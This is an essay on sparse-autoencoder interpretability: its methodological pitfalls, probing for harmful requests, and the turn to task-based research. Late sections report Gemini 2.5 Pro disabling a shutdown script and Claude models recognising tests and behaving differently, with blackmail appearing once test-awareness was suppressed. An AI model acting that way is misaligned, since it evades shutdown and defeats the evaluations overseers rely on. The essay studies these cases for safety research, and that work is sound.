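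These results are about neurons and an early labelling method, and scoring has since improved. Korznikov and colleagues, for example, test each SAE feature's description on 50 passages that activate the feature at various strengths and 50 random passages that don't. A description that fits only the strongest examples is much less likely to pass this test. The test is less effective at catching descriptions that are too broad, because random passages seldom contain text that fits the description but doesn't activate the feature. With 50 random passages, the chance of catching the mistake about 2001 is still only about 5%.

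Labels for SAE features can also miss a real concept. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) reports a feature that, given one Italian subject and one other, is more active on the Italian one 98.9% of the time. GPT-4o described it as "names of researchers and scientific authors", so a researcher browsing the labels for Italy would have missed it.

### Features that skip cases they seem to cover

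In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) tested recall without using a written label. They gave 15 passages that activate a feature to GPT-4.1-mini, had it write ten similar ones, and counted how many of the new passages also activated the feature. They left labels out since including them made the new passages less likely to activate the feature, apparently because the labels were often too general.

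Their results are fairly reassuring. In a dictionary of a million features for Gemma 2, most of the features they tested scored well. Of the 1,347 features with the best automated interpretability scores, 82 (about 6%) fired on half or fewer of the new passages, and 23 of those fired on a fifth or fewer. The quality of the new passages doesn't explain these failures. Annotators who didn't know where each passage came from judged 79% of the failed passages indistinguishable from the feature's real examples, compared with 83% when they judged actual examples from the same feature.

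There is still reason for caution, because the researchers had to exclude 79% of the features in dictionaries of this size, which either fired too rarely or stopped firing when the passages were shortened. Average sensitivity was also lower in larger dictionaries. The test is also narrower than a measure of recall for a broad label. If the top examples of the invented legal feature were all software licences, it might fire on every new software licence but miss nearly all other legal text.

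One cause of missed cases is feature absorption, which Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) named and explained in *A is for Absorption*. In one dictionary for Gemma 2, feature 6510 seems to represent words that start with S. It fires on most of them, but not on "short". The dictionary has another feature for the word "short", which also represents the word's first letter in place of feature 6510.

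Absorption happens because it lowers the SAE's sparsity penalty. Let s and t be perpendicular unit vectors, where s is the direction for "starts with S" and t is the direction for "short". To represent the word "short", the SAE must reconstruct s + t. It can use two features, each with strength 1, for a penalty of 2λ, or a single feature along (s + t)/√2 with strength √2, for a penalty of about 1.41λ. Both options reconstruct s + t exactly, so training favours the single feature, and the "starts with S" feature learns not to activate on "short". The same thing happens whenever one concept implies another, as "algebra" implies "mathematics".

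Chanin and colleagues confirmed this by experiment. The "short" feature points only slightly in the "starts with S" direction, but it fires about five times as strongly as feature 6510, so it contributes about as much in that direction. Switching it off disrupted the model's ability to name the first letter of "short". After the researchers removed the small "starts with S" component, switching the feature off no longer had a significant effect. The first-letter information was in the "short" feature, where a reader of feature 6510's dashboard would not have looked.

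Researchers found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and changing the dictionary's size or sparsity didn't eliminate it. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for comparing SAEs, gives the example of a "starts with S" feature that fires on 95% of words starting with S and misses an arbitrary 5%. This is a mild failure for someone who wants a rough idea of what the model represents, but it could be serious if the feature is supposed to detect deception and the missing 5% includes important cases.

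Absorption is hard to notice while browsing, because every example on the dashboard fits the feature's apparent meaning. Chanin and colleagues say it leads to "a false sense of understanding". To find the gaps, they trained a linear probe to detect a word's first letter, then looked for words that the probe detected and the feature missed. This method works only for concepts that have already been chosen and can be labelled, so it would be little use to someone opening features at random.

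### Structure that was already in the text

The comparison of trained and random Pythia models showed that some readable features may come from the text rather than from anything the model learned. How much this undermines dashboards depends on the details of that comparison.

Heap and colleagues used several kinds of random network. In one, they replaced every weight with noise that had the same average and spread as the trained weights. In another, they did this but kept the trained token embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token when it enters the model. They also used the original models as they were before training. The interpretability scores were similar to those for the trained models, and SAEs also reconstructed the random networks' activations about as accurately. In the smallest models, however, the random networks' features scored noticeably lower on interpretability,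 and the gap closed only as the models grew.

The paper caused some alarm. In a forum thread titled *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE = dead salmon news?* ("ELI5" means "explain like I'm five"), several commenters said the problem was the scoring. Single-token features, which are common in random networks, are the easiest to describe, and their descriptions make it trivial to predict when they fire. Uninteresting features can therefore produce high average scores.

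One commenter also quoted an earlier test by Bricken and colleagues, who trained an SAE on a version of their small model with random weights. Its dictionary contained many single-token features and others that fired on arbitrary parts of recognisable contexts, such as computer code. The researchers couldn't find sensible interpretations for the second group. People who read the dashboards therefore noticed a difference that later did not show up in the average scores for larger models. This supports reading dashboards, though a blind comparison, in which readers don't know which network each dashboard came from, would be stronger evidence.

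Heap and colleagues broadly agree with the replies. They leave open whether SAEs find something in trained models and argue only that high average scores don't prove it. They also mention a chess experiment in which SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones. Chess may be a fairer test than language because many words are both rare and meaningful, while useful chess concepts needn't correspond to anything rare in the text of a game.

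Korznikov and colleagues' partly random SAEs raise a similar worry about more practical tests. The researchers measured how well the single best feature in a dictionary could identify a concept, such as the sentiment of a review or the language of a program. Partly random SAEs averaged 0.69 and normal ones 0.72, while guessing would score 0.5. The researchers also tried to edit facts, for example by making the model place Paris in Japan while still saying that Parisians speak French. Here the partly random SAEs scored 0.73 and the normal ones 0.72.

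The editing result is less surprising given that the version that matched normal SAEs had directions that were far from purely random. They could move up to about 37° from their random starting points, which allows a learned component of length sin 37°, or about 0.6. When the researchers froze the directions, the editing score fell to around 0.6, but freezing them made much less difference to how well the best single feature identified a concept. The researchers think this is because almost any concept will match some of the tens of thousands of features by chance.

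A researcher who finds a striking feature can run the same procedure on a randomised copy of the network and see whether an equally striking one appears. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends such comparisons for every interpretability method, and suggests randomising only part of the network to answer narrower questions. For example, if a pattern survives when the researcher randomises everything except the token embeddings, it was probably already in the embeddings.

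### Many looks

The salmon in the title comes from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Their standard analysis found spots in the fish's brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. A scan measures so many spots that some will match any pattern by chance, and the analysis hadn't corrected for this. The 2025 paper reports a similar test on AI, which ran 300 sentences from film reviews through a BERT with random weights and checked many components of its activations for a correlation with the sentiment of the review. Several correlations passed the usual threshold for statistical significance, although the network had learned nothing.

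A researcher who browses many features can come across some that look striking only by chance. Suppose this is true of one meaningless feature in 1,000. A dictionary of 16,384 features, a common size, could contain about 16 of them. A reader who opens features at random would have about an even chance of seeing at least one in the first 700. Someone who searches the labels or sorts the features by score might find several in an afternoon.

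How much 16 flukes matter depends on how many striking features are real. If the dictionary contains 300 real ones, the flukes make up only about 5% of the striking features, but if it contains four, they make up 80%. A reader can't tell from the dashboards which is the case, because a convincing fluke looks like a real discovery.

The rate of 1 in 1,000 is only an assumption, and it depends on what counts as striking. In the BERT study, both annotators saw a pattern in 14% of the random sets of sentences, and only one did in another 38%. Many of those patterns were probably weak, but the annotators were free to notice any theme, as people who browse usually are. Some annotators found patterns far more readily than others. Leavitt and Morcos compare visual inspection to a Rorschach test, in which people see their own preoccupations in inkblots.

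SAE researchers made fun of this themselves in a 2024 April Fools' post that solemnly interprets absurd features, including one whose activation strengths spell out "let me out of the box" in Morse code.

Olah and Jermyn's signal of structure avoids this problem, because a pattern far too complex to arise by chance is convincing no matter how many features the researcher looked at. But most dashboards show something much simpler, such as twenty passages on the same subject.

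For ordinary patterns, a researcher needs fresh data. The examples that suggested an interpretation can't also test it, since the researcher noticed the feature because those examples fitted. The researcher should instead write down what the feature ought to do, collect passages that played no part in forming the idea, and then count the successes and failures. If each of the 16 flukes has a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing, the expected number that pass is 0.016. The prediction has to come first, because someone who sees the new passages before committing to one can find a new theme in them. It is also better to take the new passages from a different source, because a pattern like neuron 221's song titles would still fit any number of extra Quora questions.

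Researchers can do this for the few features they write about, but hardly for every feature they see. Someone who reads 500 dashboards might test three interpretations properly. The other 497 remain impressions, and these presumably make up much of the intuition that browsing is supposed to build. If Tian and colleagues' 6% applied to 500 clear-looking features, about 30 of them would miss at least half of the passages they seem to cover. The errors also wouldn't cancel out. Looking only at top examples makes features seem purer than they are, and never seeing the missed cases makes them seem more complete. A researcher who browses a lot without testing could therefore end up with a picture of the model that is consistently too tidy.

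### Features that depend on the random seed

A feature can pass all these tests and still be only one of several ways to divide up what the model represents. Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs on the same layer of Pythia 160M, each from different random starting weights. About 35% of the features in a typical SAE had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Features that appeared in more SAEs tended to be easier to interpret, but many of the unmatched ones were still clearly interpretable. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and the most similar feature in another SAE was almost unrelated to it.

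"Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features" compares sparse autoencoders (SAEs) that differ only in their random seed, and concludes that no single SAE's dictionary is a complete list of the features the model truly uses. The dictionaries overlapped more when they were smaller and when the SAEs were trained with the older L1 sparsity penalty.

In a larger study, *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs with 16,384 features each on one layer of GPT-2. For each feature in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 contained a feature whose direction was within about 46° of its own. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of them. Most features appeared in either nearly all the SAEs or almost none.

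The stable features also contributed more to the SAE's copy of the activations. Removing some of them made the copy much worse than removing four times as many unstable features, a number the researchers chose because unstable features fire less often. The unstable features were more often about the surface of the text. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of their automated descriptions and 11% of those for stable features, while "phrase" appeared in 4% of the unstable features' descriptions and 32% of the stable ones'. GPT-5 could tell stable from unstable features with 88% accuracy from the descriptions alone. A reader can therefore avoid many of the unstable features without training a second SAE by concentrating on features about meaning and grammar and being wary of ones about fragments of words.

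The unstable features don't reappear individually, but together they cover much the same region of the activation space in every dictionary, so they aren't simply noise. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) offers an explanation. A model may represent some concepts as a curved surface instead of a set of separate directions, and an SAE can cover that surface with patches in many equally good ways. If a model arranges colours in a circle, for example, one dictionary might have separate patches for reds and oranges while a second has a single patch centred on reddish orange, and both would describe the circle correctly.

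Someone browsing the second dictionary would see consistent examples of the reddish-orange feature, and their interpretation of when it fires could pass every test on fresh data. They would still be wrong to conclude that the model has a special category for reddish orange. A researcher can avoid this mistake by looking for the feature in another dictionary and, if it isn't there, examining the neighbouring features to see what they represent together. An ordinary dashboard makes this check easier to forget because it shows one feature at a time.

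## The case for starting from a task

A researcher can confirm an interpretation on fresh passages and in a second dictionary and still not know whether it is useful. Some researchers therefore want to judge interpretability by what it lets people do. They would pick a task that people want done with a model, such as catching dangerous requests, and test whether a method helps people do it better than they could without it.

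Google DeepMind's interpretability team adopted this view in 2025, after spending much of 2024 on SAEs. In a March post, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues explain that nobody has a list of a model's true features to compare an SAE's features with. They saw far more structure in SAEs than chance would produce, but when they typed an arbitrary sentence into Neuronpedia, the features that activated often had no clear explanation. They reasoned that if SAEs were going to help with hard problems, such as spotting a deceptive model, they should already let people do something new on a task defined without reference to interpretability. Even an SAE that only came close to the best existing method, but worked differently, would have encouraged them.

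### Detecting harmful requests

The task was to tell whether a user was asking for something harmful. The team took harmful requests from a public safety benchmark and harmless ones from a public set of instructions. To make the task harder, they wrapped some harmful requests in jailbreaks, which are texts meant to trick a chatbot into breaking its rules. They also put harmful-looking text inside innocent requests, such as asking how many words the text contained. They labeled each request by the user's intent, so a harmful request counted as harmful whether or not the model would have complied.

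This gave them 4,046 training examples and 1,014 validation examples of the same kinds. Another 3,850 examples were out of distribution, meaning they came from different datasets and used jailbreaks and innocent wrappers absent from the training data. These mattered most, because a detector in real use will receive requests unlike those it was trained on.

The main baseline was a dense linear probe, which can use all the model's activations at one layer (the twentieth layer of Gemma 2 9B worked best). The team expected this probe to pick up accidental patterns in the training data. They expected a probe limited to a few meaningful features to pick up fewer of these patterns and therefore do better on unfamiliar prompts.

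Instead, the dense probe did best out of distribution. Each probe's score is the chance that it ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The dense probe scored 1.0 on the training and validation data and 0.999 out of distribution. Probes that used a single SAE feature did much worse and could not even fit the training data. Probes that used about 20 features fitted the training data and did well on the validation data, but were distinctly worse than the dense probe out of distribution.

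The SAEs might have been at a disadvantage because they were trained on ordinary text rather than the model's own conversations. The team tried fine-tuning them on chat data and retraining them from scratch, and both helped about equally. Fine-tuning closed around half the gap to the dense probe, and in some cases the best single feature came close to the probe's performance.

The team also trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstructions of the activations. These probes scored about 0.002 lower than a probe on the original activations for familiar kinds of prompt, but 0.048 lower out of distribution. With a fine-tuned SAE, the out-of-distribution gap was 0.039. The SAE was therefore losing information about harmful intent that the probes needed mainly for unfamiliar kinds of prompt.

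Some algebra shows how a probe on a few features can fail. Let w be the probe's list of weights and dᵢ the direction of feature i. Since the reconstruction is a sum of feature directions, the probe's output on it is

w · x̂ = w · b + Σᵢ fᵢ (w · dᵢ)

A dense probe on the reconstruction is a weighted sum over all the features, and a 20-feature probe keeps only 20 of the terms. The smaller probe works well if those 20 have most of the weight, but it discards most of the evidence of harmful intent if that evidence is spread thinly over hundreds of features.

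Smith and colleagues think this may be part of the explanation. The SAE may also have learned the relevant concepts badly or missed some, and its features for accidental patterns may be as clean as those for meaningful ones. They suspect a mixture of these causes, and are no longer sure that even a perfect SAE should beat a linear probe at detecting harmful requests. This doubt makes the result weaker evidence about how well SAEs describe a model, but the result is still a good reason to use a linear probe for this task.

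### A flaw in the dataset

Features did help the team find flaws in its data. In an early version, one of the features that best separated harmful prompts from harmless ones seemed to be a question-mark feature. The harmless set included questions, but the harmful examples were all instructions, so a detector could have scored well by looking for question marks. The team found other accidental differences in formatting, such as prompts that ended in brackets, and removed them before running the final experiment.

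The researchers had a task, which gave them a way to rank the features and a reason to be suspicious of a question mark near the top. They weren't opening features at random, although the finding looks like a success for browsing because nobody had set out to ask whether punctuation gave the answer away. The SAE doesn't have to come from the model that will use the data, because the flaw is in the data itself. A researcher could look for it with an SAE for a small public model before training anything on a larger one.

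Without the clean-up, the dense probe would presumably have learned the question-mark pattern too, and done worse on unfamiliar prompts. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison therefore understates what the SAE contributed. They also think they might have found the flaw without an SAE, given more time, for example by running the linear probe over a large body of ordinary text and reading the passages that score highest.

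### Stronger baselines on 113 datasets

A single task could be a bad fit for SAEs. Subhash Kantamneni, Joshua Engels and colleagues tested SAEs much more broadly in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, using 113 datasets, each built around a yes-or-no question. Examples include whether a headline made the front page, whether one sentence implies another, and whether an athlete plays basketball.

They looked for conditions in which ordinary probes struggle, because meaningful features might help there. They cut the training data to as few as two examples, varied the share of positive examples from 5% to 95%, and flipped up to half of the labels at random. For eight datasets, they changed the test prompts, such as by translating them. They also ran the probes under standard conditions, with up to 1,024 training examples.

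The SAE probes used 16 or 128 features. The baselines were logistic regression, the usual linear probe, and four other standard classifiers, including boosted decision trees and a small neural network. To measure what SAE probes add to those five methods, Kantamneni and colleagues chose the method with the best validation score for each dataset and measured it on separate test data, once with SAE probes among the options and once without. They call this the "quiver of arrows". For the flipped labels and altered prompts, the validation data were misleading, so they compared an SAE probe directly with logistic regression.

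Under standard conditions, an SAE probe scored best on validation data for 14 of the 113 datasets, but including SAE probes among the options slightly lowered the average test score. This can happen because a method sometimes scores best on validation data by luck. Including SAE probes didn't raise the average score when data was scarce or unbalanced either, and logistic regression generally did better than the SAE probe on flipped labels and altered prompts.

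One of the failures would be easy to miss on a dashboard. A feature for mentions of living rooms scored 0.99 at detecting the phrase "living room" in English prompts, but only 0.64 after the researchers translated the prompts into French. When they tried the phrase in 15 other languages, the feature fired most strongly on the English and not at all on the French. They also had a language model pick out and remove irrelevant features from probes for three of the altered datasets. This improved the results slightly on two of them, but the gains were much smaller than what the probes had lost when the prompts changed.

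Some early results did favour SAEs. The main experiments looked only at the last token of each prompt, but Anthropic researchers had reported a slight advantage for SAE probes that used each feature's highest activation anywhere in the prompt. Kantamneni and colleagues tried this on 60 datasets, and the share on which the SAE probe won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. But this gave the SAE probe the whole prompt and the baseline just one token. Their fairer baseline learns two lists of weights, q and v, and computes

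Σₜ aₜ (xₜ · v), where aₜ = exp(xₜ · q) / Σₛ exp(xₛ · q)

Here xₜ is the list of activations at token t. The weights q determine how much each token counts, and v scores the tokens for the concept. When this baseline was included, the SAE probes' share of wins fell to 8.7%. That is a difference of only six or seven of the 60 datasets, but it more than halved the probes' apparent advantage.

The same thing happened, less completely, when they used features to find flaws in datasets. One feature seemed to fire on ungrammatical sentences, including many that a well-known grammar dataset labels as correct. Three language models then labeled 1,000 of the sentences, and their majority vote differed from 25% of the dataset's labels. In a second dataset, used for telling human writing from ChatGPT's, a punctuation feature led the researchers to notice that AI texts more often ended in a full stop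 and human texts in a space. They later found that logistic regression could also expose both problems.

The grammar feature's one remaining advantage was that it was considerably more accurate on the mislabelled sentences than logistic regression trained on the original labels. This makes sense because the SAE was trained without those labels. The researchers used them only to choose the feature, so it was less likely to reproduce the dataset's mistakes.

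The study has limits as a test of SAEs. The researchers ran the main comparisons at the layer where the baselines did best, which may not be the layer where an SAE's features are clearest. They call their work a single data point, and say that even a list of the model's true concepts might give a probe only a mild advantage. They also compared eight SAE designs released between October 2023 and December 2024 and found no statistically significant improvement in probing. Over that period, SAE researchers had been improving their designs on measures such as reconstruction error, but this had not clearly made the features more useful for probing.

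### What Google DeepMind gave up

Smith and colleagues say their probing results were disheartening but not enough on their own to make them change direction. Other groups were getting similar results. Farrell and colleagues tried to make a model forget dangerous biological knowledge by holding related features at fixed values, and found this less effective than existing methods. Wu and colleagues found that simple methods beat SAEs at steering, and Apollo Research found that linear probes beat SAE probes at detecting deception. The steering result is still disputed. *Methodological disaster zone*, a Stanford page of rap lyrics about the field's arguments, mentions a reply to Wu and colleagues whose title says that SAEs can outperform simple baselines.

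Features also had a few successes, such as doing better than the baselines at stopping a model from writing regular expressions (a notation for searching text) when labelled data was scarce. But Smith and colleagues thought that convincing cases should be easier to find if SAEs were a big step forward.

The team stopped prioritising fundamental SAE research, meaning work to understand SAEs and build better ones. In its March post, it still considered SAEs a useful tool, particularly for exploring mysterious behaviour, and encouraged work on their known flaws, but it suggested that the field had invested too much in SAEs. The team planned to move on to other problems, including how fine-tuning changes a model and how models reason at length.

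Nine months later, the same team released Gemma Scope 2, which McDougall and colleagues believe is the largest open release of interpretability tools by an AI laboratory. To make it, they stored about 110 petabytes of data and trained more than a trillion parameters. Their technical paper says they were responding to a surge of research that used SAEs. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* repeats that fundamental SAE research is no longer a priority and offers the tools as a service to other researchers.

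Gemma Scope 2 also uses a penalty like the one Smith and colleagues described in March, which nearly eliminated features that fire on a large share of tokens. Its training method, called Matryoshka, reduces feature absorption. Google DeepMind did change its priorities, but it continued to work on SAEs.

### Proxy tasks and a two-week limit

The December 2025 post *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* turns these lessons into a way of choosing projects. Google DeepMind's researchers say they learned little in 2024 about whether SAEs could make any activation readable, because they measured progress by reconstruction error and sparsity. Lower error seemed better, but nobody knew how low it needed to be or what an SAE could do at that level.

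They now begin with a "North Star", a goal that would make powerful AI safer if achieved. The systems they worry about mostly don't exist yet, so they also choose a proxy task, which stands in for the goal and can be measured on today's models. If the North Star is to stop future models from behaving differently when tested, the proxy task might be to suppress that behaviour in a current model. They judge a proxy task by whether success at it would convince them that they were closer to the goal.

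For a project that aims at understanding, the proxy task can be a prediction instead of a benchmark, such as that a certain change to the prompt will stop a model from deceiving the user. The prediction should be about what the model does, not about its features. The post says that steering a model to blackmail more often is better evidence than showing that a feature has some causal effect and that its dashboard appears to be about being tested. Requiring predictions about behavior would exclude most conclusions people draw from browsing alone.

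They also recommend trying the simplest methods first. In one of their own projects, they examined why Gemini 2.5 Pro, while working through maths problems, sometimes disabled a script meant to shut it down. This looked like self-preservation. The researchers read the model's written reasoning, and the model appeared confused about whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown took priority. When they changed the prompt to say that shutdown came first, the model always complied, so they had their answer without examining its activations.

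This approach still allows exploration, but with a time limit. The team tries to find out within two weeks whether a direction is promising, and advises others to adjust the limit to the cost of their experiments. Every few days, researchers should stop and ask what the big idea is and whether they have been sidetracked. When the time is up, they should look for a proxy task that confirms what they found, ideally after talking to someone outside the project. If they can't find one, they may extend the limit once.

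The team also prefers to explore settings that resemble future systems. It excludes small models such as GPT-2 Small unless a project has an especially convincing goal, because their quirks may not carry over. Much casual browsing on Neuronpedia happens in such models. The team also explored records of Gemini 3 Pro's training and found oddities, such as the model writing that its trust in reality was fading. The researchers say this work was much less productive before they had a guiding goal, or "North Star", in mind.

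The post doesn't measure any of this. The two-week limit comes from the team's experience, and nobody has compared researchers who work with and without a limit.

### Measuring misalignment in Claude Sonnet 4.5

The post's main example is from Anthropic, whose existing alignment tests unexpectedly found a 0% rate of misaligned behaviour in Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and Google DeepMind's researchers say it was choosing the most ethical action to pass them. When Jack Lindsey's team subtracted a direction associated with being tested from the model's activations, the measured rate rose to about 8%.

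A pair of prompts gave a better direction than an SAE did for steering a model on the idea of being in a test. Google DeepMind's researchers find this significant because in 2024 they would have predicted that SAEs would make it easier to steer on abstract ideas like this one. The result is also their best argument for simple methods, since it comes from a real safety check on a leading model.

SAE features played a larger part in the work than this suggests. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* covers how the model's internal representations changed during training. According to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*, features for "fake or suspicious content" and for "rationalism and AI safety" grew stronger, and they responded to emails designed to tempt the model into blackmail. *Tim Hua's Shortform* describes how the researchers steered with features as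 well as with contrasting prompts, and could reduce how often the model mentioned being tested. The features therefore helped show what was changing inside the model, though a simpler method steered it better.

The 8% also needs careful interpretation. Hua reports that suppressing awareness of tests only sometimes led to more misaligned responses. The direction might also contain something related to misalignment, so subtracting it could cause the bad behaviour rather than reveal it. Google DeepMind's researchers raise this possibility but don't think it happened here.

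The case is a slightly awkward example of starting from a task, because Lindsey's team reached the result by exploring. It is better evidence for confirming a discovery with a task than for choosing the task first.

The problem persists. In its June 2026 assessment of Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that the model mentions being tested significantly more than earlier models did, and that tests and real use appear largely distinguishable in its internal representations. So far, Anthropic has seen only modest effects on the model's behaviour.

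### What other teams did

Some researchers had stopped working on SAEs before Google DeepMind's announcement. Daniel Tan writes that he committed fully to SAE-based work in the hope of understanding language models end to end, but that doing the research turned him against it. He thinks the field is conceptually stuck because researchers can't agree on what features are or how to extract them.

OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes training new models whose steps are easier to trace, rather than untangling an ordinary model afterwards. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* calls this a very ambitious bet that complements the analysis of ordinary models.

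Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, defended that ambition in a personal post four days after Google DeepMind's. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025) agrees that researchers need feedback, but says they can get it without a practical task. For example, they can replace a model's activations with the values that a written explanation predicts, and see how much worse the model performs. Gao says that every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests of this kind, which leaves plenty of room to measure progress. In 2022, researchers explained one simple behaviour with more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels. Gao's group can now explain behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, though in models it trained to be easy to read.

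Anthropic continued to use features in its safety assessments while adding other tools. Another of its system cards lists "feature activation monitoring" among the methods it used to investigate cases where a model left out concerning information. In May 2026, it also published Natural Language Autoencoders, which train Claude to translate activations into readable text.

These teams don't amount to a general retreat from SAEs. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) lists pragmatic interpretability as a separate research agenda with 30 to 60 full-time-equivalent researchers. In his introduction to an interview with Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's team, Robert Wiblin says hundreds of people now work in the field. If both figures are roughly right, only a minority of the field was following Nanda's approach in 2025, which fits his team's impression that most of the field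 prefers curiosity-driven work.

### Objections to judging by tasks

Researchers can do well on a proxy task without getting closer to the real goal. Google DeepMind gives the example of a lie detector that reacts only when a model writes something like "I should lie now". It could get a perfect score on a benchmark full of such admissions and miss every lie the model planned more carefully. The team proposes to keep looking for ways that success on the task could fail to advance the goal, to test on different data, and to change the task if necessary. This is sensible, but it relies on the researchers' judgement, which the proxy task was supposed to make less important. The gap between task and goal also affects the team's March experiment, since a near-perfect score on 3,850 prompts doesn't show that a probe would catch a kind of jailbreak nobody has invented yet.

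Yogesh, in *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* (2026), objects that focusing on tasks leaves less room for understanding. Interpretability can be judged by whether it teaches people something true about a model or by whether it improves a measurement, such as how often the model deceives. Pragmatic researchers say they want both. Yogesh expects them to end up favoring the measurement, because it is easier to see and is used to decide which projects continue. They then take on the difficulty of working with a model's internals while competing against people who don't, and may end up with neither the best results nor much understanding. His example is Anthropic's Natural Language Autoencoders. Anthropic says that nobody can tell which part of an activation led to a given explanation, and that the explanation may describe something that isn't there.

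The March experiment partly supports him. It showed clearly that the dense probe was better, but left several possible explanations for why. That result is enough for someone who only needs a detector, but it explains little about how the model represents harmful intent. Still, the team did publish the possible explanations, and each suggests further experiments. The team's rule that a prediction can serve as a proxy task also allows projects that produce only understanding, provided researchers choose them.

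Bau rejects the ranking of goals behind the pragmatic approach. He accepts that detecting deception is useful, but thinks the most important interpretability research expands what people understand, so that they don't end up ignorant in a world full of capable machines. For someone with this aim, the task is human understanding, and a probe that detects harmful intent perfectly doesn't achieve that if no one learns anything from it.

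The harshest criticism came from Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety. In a comment on the December post, he thanked Nanda for changing direction openly, since "Most people pivot quietly", but said the whole programme was misguided and its disappointing results entirely foreseeable. He had left interpretability out of *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, his 2021 list of research priorities, for this reason. He partly blames a culture of genius worship, particularly around Chris Olah, for the field's long commitment to interpretability. Many readers disagreed with the comment.

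A reply to Gao's post gives a better argument for pessimism. A capable model absorbs a great deal of the world's detail, more than any person can hold in their head. Answering one question at a time doesn't fully avoid the problem, because to be certain of an answer, one must rule out hidden structure elsewhere in the model that would change it. This is a strong objection to complete understanding but a much weaker one to partial understanding, which was enough to make Anthropic's tests informative again. Google DeepMind's researchers share Hendrycks's doubts about full reverse-engineering, but think work on models' internals has produced useful tools and taught skills that apply to other safety problems.

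### Known concepts and unknown ones

Nearly all the negative results involve concepts that researchers chose in advance. *Position* (2025), a paper that urges researchers to use SAEs "to discover unknowns", argues that these results are therefore weak evidence about exploration. Probing and steering experiments start from a known concept, but a researcher searching for whatever biases a model or predicts a health outcome has yet to find the concept. Google DeepMind's researchers largely agree. They consider SAEs powerful for discovering things nobody had thought to look for, such as features for whether a model recognises a name, but would rather build a dataset once they know what to study.

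The distinction is sound, within limits. Researchers can't train a linear probe for a concept that nobody has thought of, so a probe can't outperform an SAE on such concepts. An SAE can also be useful without finding all of them. Suppose a model has 100 important concepts that no researcher has considered, and a dictionary contains clear features for 30 of them. Even if a probe would outperform each of those features, a patient reader of the dictionary could still learn of up to 30 new concepts.

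But known concepts can help show what a dictionary leaves out. The dense probe showed that Gemma's activations contain almost perfect information about harmful intent, yet the team's original SAEs had no single feature that captured it. Someone who browsed those dictionaries without already having harmful intent in mind might have seen features for violence or profanity and missed it altogether. The model may not treat harmful intent as one concept, in which case it was correct to split it across features, but the reader would still have missed something that matters to people. A feature found by browsing can therefore be worth following up, but not finding one is very little evidence that the model lacks the concept. In the invented example, a reader who finds no feature for a concept could be looking for one of the 70 that have none.

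To find out whether SAEs are good for exploring, researchers would have to compare them with other methods, such as reading the data, reading a model's written reasoning, or reading the passages on which a probe scores highest. The flawed datasets come closest to such a comparison, and there the simpler methods seemed to do just as well. But Kantamneni and colleagues found the grammar mistakes and the stray full stops with SAE features, and only afterwards showed that logistic regression could find them too. A flaw is much easier to find with a second method when researchers already know what it is. They could make a fairer comparison by giving the same flawed dataset to two groups who don't know what is wrong with it, one with feature dashboards and one without, and recording how long each group takes to find the flaw.

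## What exploration has found

Few studies compare exploring features with other ways of learning about a model, apart from tests in which auditors search for planted behaviours. Most of the evidence is a handful of published discoveries. A discovery is evidence for open-ended browsing only if browsing led to it, and for feature tools more generally only if a simpler method would have missed it or taken longer.

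### The Spider-Man neuron

The best-known discovery from browsing is older than the current work on SAEs. In January 2021, OpenAI announced CLIP, a vision model trained to match images with text. Michael Petrov wrote code to collect the images that most strongly activated each of its neurons. While looking through these images, he and Gabriel Goh came across a neuron that responds to spiders, to pictures of the written word "spider", and to Spider-Man. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) compares such neurons to brain cells that each respond to photographs, sketches and the written name of one famous person.

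This was pure browsing, because nobody had set out to find a neuron that responded to both pictures and writing. The team then found neurons for emotions, regions, art styles and counting, partly with a search tool that Goh built for the purpose.

The discovery also led to a test. One neuron responds both to piggy banks and to the string "$$$", and OpenAI reports that forcing it to fire could make CLIP classify a dog as a piggy bank. Handwritten text in a photograph often fooled the model too. But the attacks came only partly from studying neurons. Alec Radford, who developed CLIP, was the first to notice that it was learning to read, and he proposed the attacks once the team knew that it used text to classify images. Anyone who tried CLIP on photographs of signs and labels might have found the same weakness.

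Looking at the neurons probably helped more with associations that nobody had a reason to test, such as the link between a "Middle East" neuron and terrorism. The team also found a neuron that fires for both dark-skinned people and gorillas, but an earlier photo-tagging scandal had already made that association obvious to check.

OpenAI also describes a failed search, which is unusual. Its researchers noticed that CLIP could often recognise San Francisco in their own photographs, and sometimes the neighbourhood. They searched hard for a San Francisco neuron but never found one. They knew something was missing only because they had tried the model on a task.

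### Whether a model knows a name

Google DeepMind's researchers cite features for recognising a name as something nobody had thought to look for, but the published search was quite directed. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, collected the names of basketball players, films, cities and songs, and had Gemma 2 complete facts about each. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and unknown if it got them all wrong, and dropped the rest. They then scored every SAE feature in every layer:

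s = (share of known names on which it fires) − (share of unknown names on which it fires)

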